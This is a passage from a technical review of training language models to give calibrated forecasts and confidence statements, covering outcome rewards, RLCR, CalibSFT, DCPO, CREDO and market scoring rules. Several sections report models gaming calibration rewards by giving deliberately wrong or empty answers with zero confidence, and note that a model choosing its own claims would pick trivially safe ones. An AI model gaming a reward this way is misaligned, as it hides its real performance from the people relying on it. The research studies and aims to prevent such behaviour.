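In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that an American football team will win, given the situation at some point in a game. Rewarding the model according to who won the game made its calibration worse.

The first of their two reasons is noise. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of winning, and the training procedure compares a forecast of 0.6 with one of 0.5. Under the Brier score, 0.6 does better by 0.09 if the team wins and worse by 0.11 if it loses. Its average advantage is only 0.01, which is as small as the standard error even after about 100 independent results. The more than a hundred plays in a game all share one result, so even a large set of plays may contain few independent results.

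The second reason is that the reward depends only on the final probability, but training also changes the reasoning before it. Singh and colleagues found that this made the reasoning incoherent. The biology results are compatible with this, since the version of Ibis0 that reasons in text did slightly worse than the one that answers at once. However, that version also trained on fewer answers per step, which could explain the difference.

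Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, isolated the effect of noisy rewards by training two small models on school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. The first model earned more the closer it came to the correct answer. For the second, Levy treated the correct answer as a percentage chance, drew "yes" or "no" with that chance, and rewarded the model for being close to the result. After about 500 problems, the first model gave the correct answer 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A model that learned only the answer format reached about 67.5%, so the second model had learned nothing useful from the noisy rewards. But Levy used far fewer problems than the more successful experiments, which used thousands of questions.

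### Paying for agreement with a table

Singh and colleagues removed the noise from the target. They grouped past plays by game situation, calculated how often teams in each situation went on to win, and rewarded the model for matching that rate. They also prevented training from altering the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by excluding the reasoning text from the updates. The model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market.

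If the table gives 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 now beats 0.5 by 0.01 every time. But the table limits what the model can learn. Suppose teams in a certain situation win 60% of the time, and the model can see whether the quarterback is injured, as he is in half of these cases. Teams win 40% of the time with the injury and 80% without it. If the reward uses the actual results, forecasting 0.4 and 0.8 improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 compared with always forecasting 0.6. If the reward uses the table's 0.6, the same forecasts worsen the expected score by 0.04, so the model would learn to ignore the injury.

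In general, the best forecast under this reward is the table's rate, whatever other information the model has. That rate is a safe answer in a stricter sense than the base rate is, because the reward penalizes any departure from the table's rate, even a well-founded one.

A model could still improve on the table by learning how the chance of winning varies with the score and the time left. If the table has only 20 past plays for some situation, its rate there has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The model could smooth out such errors by drawing on similar situations, which would make better use of the same inputs. Singh and colleagues' results show no sign of this advantage, because a table-based estimator reached the same Brier score as the trained model. The betting market did slightly better, which they attribute to live information that neither the estimator nor the model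 had.

A designer could compromise by using the average of the table's rate and the actual result as the target. In the quarterback example, the best forecasts would then be 0.5 and 0.7. These capture three-quarters of the available improvement, and the noise in the comparison between two answers is half as large. The forecasts are too close to the table's rate, but since each lies halfway between that rate and the model's belief, anyone with the table could recover the belief.

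Levy trained models to predict the current price on Polymarket, which reflects far more information than a table of past results. On 512 questions with short news summaries, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learned to come closer to the market price than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. They couldn't copy the price because the summaries almost never included it. But the market price, like the table, limits how informative the models can become. If a model has information that the price doesn't reflect, this reward discourages it from using that information in its forecast, and a test that measures distance from the market price can't detect the loss.

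### The damage from dividing by the standard deviation

Some apparent failures of outcome training come from the training algorithm. As the previous section explained, dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation makes forecasts too extreme. In the simplest case, with two answers per question, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one gets −1. The reward then depends only on which answer was closer to the outcome, so the Brier score works like a reward for yes-or-no accuracy.

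*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports a large effect. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. The Brier scores were much closer, at 0.210 with the division and 0.206 without it, so most of the change would not be visible from those scores alone.

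### Do outcome rewards lead to base-rate answers?

The survey by Xu and colleagues gives no source for its remark that outcome rewards may encourage base-rate answers. The closest support is in Levy's thesis, which the survey cites in its next sentence, but about the use of market prices.

In that experiment, Levy trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. They consistently settled on answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy suspected that outcomes were too noisy for training at this scale.

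The result shows that outcome training can end in an uninformative constant, but it is weak evidence that the reward favours one. Unless half of the questions resolved to "yes", the models could have scored better by always forecasting the base rate instead of 50%. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted leaving in the division by the standard deviation and said that this weakens the outcome-based results. That flaw normally pushes forecasts to extremes, so it doesn't readily explain a constant 50%. But the models could have become stuck there, since in group-relative training they learn nothing from a group of identical answers.

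The larger experiments found no such collapse. A model that always gave the base rate would have an AUROC of 0.5 and no skill, while the five versions of GPT-OSS-120B had AUROCs of at least 0.735 and skill of 15% to 19%. A partial shift toward the base rate would be harder to detect, because it could leave the ranking of the forecasts, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But the model would then be underconfident, so events it called unlikely would happen less often than it predicted and events it called likely would happen more often. Turtel and colleagues found that the trained models' forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies more closely than the untrained model's did.

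## Does a model's stated confidence tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

Language models often answer a question and then state how likely the answer is to be right. This is a forecast of the event "this answer is correct", whose base rate is the model's accuracy. The safe forecast is to state that accuracy for every answer.

Tan and colleagues showed that a reward for calibration alone favours deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, because the model also picks the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports a test with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to answer well. With the Brier score as its only reward, the model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy was 0% and its Brier score was a perfect 0.

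### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which adds a reward for correctness. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. The correctness term earns p on average. By the same algebra as in Murphy's formula, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

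p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the best confidence is q = p, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. If one answer has a 60% chance and another has 30%, honest reports earn 0.36 and 0.09, and a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. (The result takes the possible answers as given. Where a model can make its answer vaguer, p² rewards that too.)

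The proof extends to other proper scores if the correctness reward is large enough to outweigh the calibration penalty, but no fixed reward is large enough for the log score. Under the log score, an honest report earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for most answers.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Expected reward with the Brier score | Expected reward with the log score |
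|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, an answer that is less than about 65% likely to be correct earns less reward than an answer that is certain to be wrong and is given zero confidence. Making the correctness reward five times as large lowers this threshold to about 2% but doesn't remove it.

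One experiment tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The instructions also allowed it to answer "−1" with zero confidence. With the log score, the model chose −1 almost every time and its accuracy fell to 0%. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time.

The log score caused no such collapse on ordinary factual questions, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier score. The researchers suggest that whether the collapse occurs depends on the data and the size of the model. Another likely reason for the difference is that the game's instructions pointed out the option of giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. On factual questions, the model would have had to discover this strategy by chance before training could reinforce it.

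### What RLCR achieved on HotpotQA

The factual questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them, so that the model would often lack evidence. The test questions included both paragraphs.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
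|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| RLCR accuracy with a constant confidence of 62.1% | 62.1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.235 |

The model trained only for correctness stated nearly 100% confidence every time, so its ECE of 0.37 is its error rate. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

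The last row is calculated for a model with RLCR's accuracy that always states 62.1% confidence, which would have a Brier score of 0.621 × 0.379 = 0.235. RLCR's skill relative to this reference is 1 − 0.21/0.235, or roughly a tenth. Most of RLCR's improvement over the correctness-only model did not require telling right answers from wrong ones. If the correctness-only model had stated 63% every time, its Brier score would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.233, about 85% of the way to RLCR's 0.21.

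An AUROC of 0.69 means that stated confidence still helps tell right answers from wrong ones, but the reward for this is small. RLCR's varying confidence raised the average reward by about 0.025 compared with a constant confidence. A model with constant confidence could gain as much by raising its accuracy by two percentage points.

A model that states nearly the same confidence for every question can also look well calibrated if its accuracy happens to match that confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, every method got about 90% right, so the correctness-only model looked well calibrated even though it stated 85% to 100% confidence whatever the question.

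### The same reward with other starting models

The researchers repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. The table compares each result with a constant confidence equal to that model's accuracy.

| Starting model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Skill over a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.24 | −1% |
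| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.28 | −19% |

All three models were trained with the same reward and had about the same accuracy, but only one had a better Brier score than it would have got by stating the same confidence for every answer. RLCR still improved the other two, whose Brier scores would have been 0.38 and 0.36 with the correctness reward alone. The reward favours informative confidence in every case, so the differences must come from the starting models or from how training changed them.

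An experiment on mathematics problems also suggests that the model's starting point matters. Before RLCR, the researchers briefly trained the model on 500 of its own solutions, each followed by an analysis in which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, described possible errors. The analyses contained no confidence figures. This training raised the final AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 with the same reward.

### Confidence values that a model rarely states

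Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined the confidence that models state before this kind of training, which they call the confidence prior. They sampled ten answers to each mathematics problem from three open models. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of the answers. They gave the same few high values to right and wrong answers.

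They then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR and two similar methods. ECE improved, falling from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14. But AUROC got worse during training, falling from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The eight answers sampled for each question had, on average, only about five different confidence values.

The model trained with RLCR also didn't lower its confidence enough on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

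Wang and colleagues prove that training adjusts rarely stated values very slowly. Suppose a model chooses from a list of confidence values and states the value cᵢ with probability πᵢ. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected calibration reward for that value is

uᵢ = −p(1 − p) − (cᵢ − p)²

The average reward is J = Σ πⱼuⱼ. The model computes the probabilities from a set of adjustable numbers called logits, one for each value. Raising the logit of value i slightly increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and reduces each other probability πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. Adding up the effects on J gives

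rate of change of J = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

This gradient determines how strongly training pushes the logit. Because of the factor πᵢ, a value the model almost never states gets almost no push, however good it is.

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and the model states 0.95 with probability 99% and 0.5 with probability 1%. The gradient for 0.5 is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. If the model stated both values equally often, the gradient would be 0.05, about 25 times as large. Training also has to estimate the gradient from samples, and a value stated 1% of the time appears in only 8% of groups of eight answers.

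The problem here is exploration, meaning how often the model tries something other than its usual output, rather than the reward, which is much higher for 0.5 than for 0.95. The proof also covers only how fast the model learns, not where it ends up. The gradient grows as the better value becomes more common, so the model could still reach that value with enough training beyond the 160 steps that Wang and colleagues ran.

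RLCR did better in the final tests than in the training curves. Average AUROC over eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 afterwards. It rose by 0.18 on AIME 2026, a competition for strong students, but by less than 0.01 on MinervaMath. One possible reason the curves looked worse is that training kept only questions to which the model gave both right and wrong answers. If the curves came from those questions, they left out the easiest comparisons, between problems the model always solves and problems it never solves.

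### Widening the range before training

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, in which the model imitates prepared examples. To make the examples, they sampled 50 answers to each training question and replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the average of two numbers: the model's success rate on the question, and 1 if that answer was correct or 0 if it was wrong.

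If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong answers 0.3. These targets average 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Under a proper score, the model therefore still does best to state 0.6 if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it can, it learns to state higher confidence in the right ones.

Because the model always solved some questions and never solved others, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues selected 349 examples for each of 100 target values so that training covered the whole range. They trained the model's confidence on all of these examples but its reasoning only on the correct ones.

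| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: Brier | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC | Other subjects: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.173 | 0.255 | 0.612 | 0.292 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.144 | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.128 | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 |

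Each figure is an average over eight benchmarks. Starting with CalibSFT also raised RLCR's accuracy by nearly two percentage points in both groups. It improved average ECE, AUROC and Brier score for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. It also roughly doubled the number of different confidence values per question during training.

The gains in discrimination were uneven. On MinervaMath, CalibSFT raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.616 to 0.730. On HotpotQA, it cut ECE from 0.198 to 0.109, but AUROC stayed at 0.59, so almost all of the improvement there was in calibration.

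Reinforcement learning also corrected calibration errors that CalibSFT had introduced. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model answered about 95% correctly. CalibSFT alone raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.31, probably because the balanced examples had taught it to state low confidence too often. RLCR brought the ECE back to 0.03.

These results fit the exploration argument but don't isolate it. CalibSFT widens the range of stated confidences, but it also teaches the model which questions it tends to get wrong. AUROC in mathematics had already risen to 0.80 before RLCR began. Starting RLCR from a model that stated equally varied but random confidences would separate the two effects.

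### Training the answer and the confidence separately

RLCR gives a whole response one reward, so when a right answer comes with a poorly chosen confidence, training reinforces or discourages both. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the gradients for accuracy and calibration can also conflict. If a model tends to be more confident in its right answers, making those answers more common raises its average confidence, but an overconfident model needs lower confidence.

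This doesn't contradict the theorem behind RLCR, which describes the best final behaviour, not how training reaches it. The argument also treats accuracy as fixed, but in practice higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues, rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness and rewards the stated confidence for being close to a target. Each reward affects only its own part of the text. The target combines the correctness of the answer with the success rate of all the answers sampled for that question.

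On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO was 60.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. A model trained only for correctness was 60.4% accurate when the researchers read its confidence from its token probabilities, but 57.4% accurate when it had to state a confidence. Much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from requiring the model to state a confidence. In Wang and colleagues' tests, RLCR was slightly more accurate than training on correctness alone.

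Ma and colleagues also ran DCPO without the separation. Accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. The missing separation can't fully explain the high ECE, because RLCR doesn't separate the two parts either and its ECE was much lower. DCPO's confidence reward may contribute, because it uses absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the target weights its two ingredients equally and the model solves a question 60% of the time. The target is then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones minimizes its expected absolute error by stating the median, 0.8, although its chance of being right is 0.6.

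Other evidence on training confidence separately is mixed. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested a version that started from the correctness-only model and trained only the uncertainty analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC reached only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. The researchers suspect that the correctness-only model was a poor starting point, since it stated nearly the same confidence every time. Wang and colleagues tested a similar two-stage method on mathematics and got an AUROC of 0.81, close to RLCR's 0.82.

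Finlay and colleagues' model, CALIBER, states one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The reward compares the first with the success rate of all sampled answers to the question and the second with the correctness of that particular answer. On mathematics problems, a 7B model trained this way had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.092 and 0.753 for RLCR. With a 30B model, the two methods performed about equally well.

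One comparison model, also with 30B parameters, stated its confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE was excellent at 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Its accuracy was 82.8%, and its Brier score of 0.143 was no better than stating the same confidence for every question would have achieved at that accuracy. The safe answer of giving every question about the same confidence therefore appeared in practice, even though the reward used squared error and favoured distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

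When Finlay and colleagues trained everything at once, the early confidences in their own method also collapsed to a few values. All answers to a question share the same target for the early confidence. If the model states nearly the same value each time, the rewards for that value barely differ, so differences in correctness dominate the comparison between answers. They prevented the collapse by first training the early confidence alone, for 400 steps with the 7B model and 100 with the 30B model.

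Their experiments also show that a high AUROC doesn't require a model to judge its individual answers. One 7B model stated its confidence after answering, but its reward compared that confidence only with the success rate on the question. Right and wrong answers to the same question had the same target confidence, yet AUROC reached 0.793. Telling easy questions from hard ones can therefore account for most of a model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Such confidence helps someone decide which questions to check, but not which of two answers to the same question to choose.

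### Information missing from the stated number

A model may have information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't convey. In the HotpotQA experiment, the correctness-only model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. However, these probabilities were far too high to use as confidences, with an ECE of 0.36.

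Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, attribute part of the loss to how a model states a number. The model samples the digits from a probability distribution, and the reader sees only the result. If it states 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half for the same answer, its expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it always stated 0.7. Models can avoid this penalty by always stating the same number for the same answer, but in practice they also reuse a few numbers for many different answers.

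Fan and colleagues therefore calculated the average confidence implied by existing models' digit probabilities, without further training. The table compares the AUROC of the two readings for versions of Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Mathematics: stated number | Mathematics: digit average | Code: stated number | Code: digit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 | 0.765 | 0.690 | 0.782 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.753 | 0.833 |
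| RLCR | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| DCPO | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.776 | 0.849 |

The RLCR model's stated numbers separate right answers from wrong ones better than those of the model trained on correctness alone, but its digit averages show no such advantage. This suggests that RLCR mainly taught the model to express information it already had. RLCR improved calibration by both measures. With digit averages, its ECE on code was 0.080, against 0.155 for the correctness-only model.

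Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, measures confidence by the relative probability of two special tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, instead of sampling a number. This quantity varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for a better value to be sampled. When Fan and colleagues kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, CREDO was right 98.6% of the time in mathematics and 88.5% in code, compared with 95.2% and 80.9% for RLCR. Part of this lead comes from better answers, because CREDO also had the highest accuracy overall.

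Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three sources of confidence in Qwen2.5 models to which they had given no confidence training. The first was the model's stated confidence, chosen from five verbal labels. The second was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations from before the model answers. The third was the level of agreement among ten sampled answers. All three were available for 842 factual and mathematical questions. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

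| Source of confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Skill over a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 15% |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 25% |
| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 28% |

Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. It stayed near the base rate, which kept its calibration error low, but it had only half the resolution that agreement among answers did. Choosing by ECE would have meant picking the least informative of the three methods. Measuring agreement, however, takes about ten times as much computation.

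The stated confidences were well calibrated because Ghosh and colleagues had recalibrated them for each combination of model and benchmark before computing the figures in the table. When the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, 87% of the ratings were 90 or higher. If a model gives nearly every answer the same rating, recalibration replaces that rating with roughly the model's accuracy on the benchmark.

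The confidence ratings were also inconsistent with the models' choices to answer or pass. In another version of the task, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and passing earned 0, so answering was worthwhile when confidence was above two-thirds. The models still passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

Recalibration also affects the resolution figures. Across all the test questions, the raw stated confidences correlated at only 0.09 with the probe's. After recalibration, the correlation was 0.83, mostly because both now reflected which benchmarks were hard for which models. Much of the 0.032 may therefore come from differences between benchmarks and models rather than any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones within a benchmark.

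## What happens when the model chooses which claims to make?

A proper scoring rule makes an honest probability the best report on a given claim, but it gives a model no reason to pick an informative claim. A model that honestly gives a claim probability p expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is about 0.02 for a claim that is 98% likely to be true and 0.24 for one that is 60% likely. If the model can choose between them, it does better with the 98% claim, regardless of whether that claim is trivial, such as a prediction of a dry day in the Sahara, or informative, such as a prediction that an untested drug will work.

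The log score leads to the same choice, with expected penalties of 0.10 and 0.67. Any proper score that treats "yes" and "no" alike does too, because the expected penalty for an honest report is then highest when the reported probability is 50%.

If the model can choose how many claims to make, it avoids all penalties by making none. A designer could prevent this by adding 0.25 to the score for each claim before subtracting the penalty, so that a forecast of 50% scores zero. An honest claim then scores 0.25 − p(1 − p) on average, which equals (p − 0.5)². The 98% claim scores 0.23 and the 60% claim scores 0.01, so the model maximizes its score by making as many easy claims as it can.

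### Paying for improvement over a reference

The reward (p − 0.5)² would make sense if nobody had known anything about any of the claims beforehand. The usual repair is to replace 0.5 with a reference forecast b for each particular claim, such as a historical rate or a market price, and to pay for the improvement:

reward = (b − y)² − (p − y)²

By the same algebra as for the gain over the base rate, the expected reward for an honest forecast is

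(p − b)²

With the log score, the expected improvement is

p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Both quantities are zero when p equals b, so a claim that everyone already believes earns no reward.

| Claim | p | b | Expected Brier penalty | Expected improvement, Brier | Expected improvement, log |
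|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certainty that everyone expects | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Likely claim that others doubt | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Near-certainty that others doubt | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 1.09 |
| Even bet that others expect to come true | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

The even bet has the worst possible Brier penalty but still earns a reward, because it corrects other people's overconfidence.

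When the model chooses which claim to make, subtracting a reference score b changes which claim is best, because each claim has its own b, whereas it doesn't change the best answer to a fixed question. For the same reason, b no longer cancels in group-relative training if the sampled answers make different claims.

RLCR, the combined reward for an answer and its confidence, is this formula with b = 0, because y − (q − y)² is the same as (0 − y)² − (q − y)². An honest 98% claim gets a reward of 0.96 on average, however obvious the claim is. This is harmless when a designer sets the questions, but a model that could choose its own would choose easy ones.

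Proper scores also differ in which claims they reward most. The Brier score rewards raising a probability from 0.1% to 5% about as much as raising one from 50% to 55%, while the log score rewards the first change about 30 times as much as the second. A designer who wants early warnings of rare events would therefore do better with the log score.

If the reference gives a claim probability b, the model gives it p, and the true probability is q, the model's expected Brier improvement over the reference is (q − b)² − (q − p)². Disagreeing with the reference therefore increases expected reward only when p is closer to q than b is, and reduces it when b is closer. A model that searches thousands of claims for its largest disagreements will find some of its own mistakes among them, and it loses reward on those.

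### Market scoring rules

Economists already use this reward to run prediction markets. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market that always displays one current forecast. Anyone who changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Repeating the current forecast earns zero, but someone who disagrees with it can expect to profit by changing it to what they believe.

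Suppose the market starts at 0.3, Ann moves it to 0.5 and Ben moves it to 0.6. Under the Brier score, Ann gains 0.24 and Ben 0.09 if the event happens, and they lose 0.16 and 0.11 if it doesn't. If 0.6 is the correct probability, Ann expects to gain 0.08 and Ben 0.01. Their combined 0.09 is what one person would expect to gain by moving the forecast from 0.3 to 0.6. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor's total payment for a given outcome depends only on the first and last forecasts.

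*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the payment in the logarithmic version as a constant times log(p′/p), where p and p′ are the old and new probabilities of the outcome that occurred. Hanson shows that the sponsor's highest expected cost is proportional to the entropy of the starting forecast. The same limit applies to a single forecaster's gain over the base rate.

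For a model that makes many claims, the important feature of a market is that the reference moves after each one. With a fixed reference of 0.3, a model could state the same 60% claim in ten wordings and expect to earn 0.09 each time. In a market, only the first would earn anything, because it would move the reference to 0.6.

Hanson also shows that one logarithmic market can cover every combination of a set of events at no extra expected cost to the sponsor. A bet that changes the probability of rain on Monday could also change the probability of rain on both Monday and Tuesday, so a bettor would not be paid twice for the same information in related claims. But the computation can become impractical when there are many events.

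Traders are less certain to report honestly when they can trade more than once. A trader who moves the forecast the wrong way and then back gains nothing if nobody else trades in between, but might profit if others react to the false signal. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) reports that honesty is an equilibrium even for traders who plan ahead, if their private information is independent given the true outcome. Copies of one language model would often violate that condition because they tend to make the same mistakes.

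### The settlement experiments

Reddy M and Karmakar propose an internal market for language models. Copies of a model would stake capital on claims, another model would price the claims immediately, and the claims would be settled later by actual outcomes. They ran an experiment with short computer programs to test the objection that such rewards favour safe, vague claims.

Each of 60 tasks had a hidden target program with four steps, chosen from six operations such as "add 1" and "square". A statistical model estimated the probability that a candidate program would match the target's output on at least two of eight inputs. In each round, the researchers ran 1,920 candidate programs and refitted the model to the results. Over twelve rounds, the model's reliability error fell from 0.0064 to 0.0039 and its resolution rose from 0.051 to 0.101. Resolution accounted for about 95% of the combined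 improvement, whereas language models trained on outcomes have improved mostly in calibration.

The researchers fixed their success criteria for a larger replication in advance. The replication used ten operations, about ten billion possible programs and 100 tasks. Over 15 rounds, resolution rose by 70% and reliability also improved.

These experiments show that learning from outcomes can make forecasts more informative without pushing them towards the base rate. (Part of the rise in resolution could instead come from the share of true claims moving closer to 50%, because this raises the uncertainty term, which limits resolution.) But every claim had the same form and the statistical model supplied only the probability, so the experiments belong to the case where the question is fixed. Reddy M and Karmakar acknowledge that they did not test an agent that strategically chooses its claims,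 and that such an agent could still pick easy ones.

One proposed way to prevent trivially safe claims is for a benchmark to score resolution explicitly. Resolution alone would not be enough, because a model that chooses its claims also chooses their base rate. Suppose it makes 50 claims of the form "no rain in this part of the Sahara tomorrow" at 98%, and 50 of the form "rain in this part of the Sahara tomorrow" at 2%. If it is calibrated, half of its claims come true, and its resolution is 0.48², or 0.23, out of a possible 0.25. Its skill over that base rate is 92%, although we have learned nothing from it. If each claim is instead scored against its own reference probability of 0.98 or 0.02, the model's expected reward is zero.

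### Rewards for surprise

A simpler way to discourage obvious claims is to reward surprise. In the improvement formula, this means keeping only the reference's squared error, (b − y)². If the reference is correct, the expected reward is b(1 − b), which is also the expected penalty of an honest forecast. Training should then favor claims as uncertain as a coin toss, which earn the maximum expected reward of 0.25.

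An agent rewarded for prediction errors can become fixed on random noise, because its errors there never shrink (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026, *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*). Reinforcement learning researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Later methods rewarded learning progress, which is how fast the errors fall. Rewarding improvement over a reference also avoids the problem, because no forecast of a fair coin can beat 50%.

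*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system that uses surprise to choose scientific hypotheses. A language model receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it and analyses the result. To measure surprise, the system prompts a language model several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result, and calculates how far the model's belief has moved.

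Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test and 0 times out of 10 afterwards. The system starts with one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" and adds all the real answers, so the estimated belief falls from 9/12, or 75%, to 9/22, or 41%. This counts as a surprise because the belief has crossed 50%. If 3 of the 10 later answers had been "true", the belief would have fallen only to 55%, and the reward would have been zero. The search then uses more of its budget on hypotheses related to those that produced surprises.

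Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods that used the same reward. This shows that the search works, but not that its discoveries are valuable. The researchers therefore asked people with postgraduate science degrees to assess hypotheses from four datasets, and these people were surprised by 67% of the discoveries that AutoDiscovery had classed as surprising. When the search instead used the model's own opinion of whether a hypothesis was surprising, the figure was 11%.

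AutoDiscovery uses its reward to guide a search and doesn't change the model's parameters. Training on the same reward would be risky if the model supplied its own prior belief. A model that considered a hypothesis 90% likely could report 10% before the test and earn a reward when the result supported the hypothesis. The prior would have to come from a model that the training doesn't change.

Expected information gain avoids this problem and the noisy TV problem if the designer supplies the possible hypotheses. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses it as a reward for training language models to choose experiments. The reward is how much an experiment should narrow down a finite list of hypotheses, averaged over every hypothesis and possible result. An unrelated coin toss gets no reward because its result doesn't help narrow the list. Averaging also keeps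 the reward from depending on the luck of a single result, much as in the calculation for choosing experiments with Ibis0. The model can choose only how to tell the listed hypotheses apart, so this reward doesn't help with deciding what is worth investigating.

### Discoveries that follow from earlier ones

AutoDiscovery compares each new result with the language model's beliefs from before the search began. If it finds that income predicts education in a dataset, it can still count a slightly different version of the same relationship as surprising.

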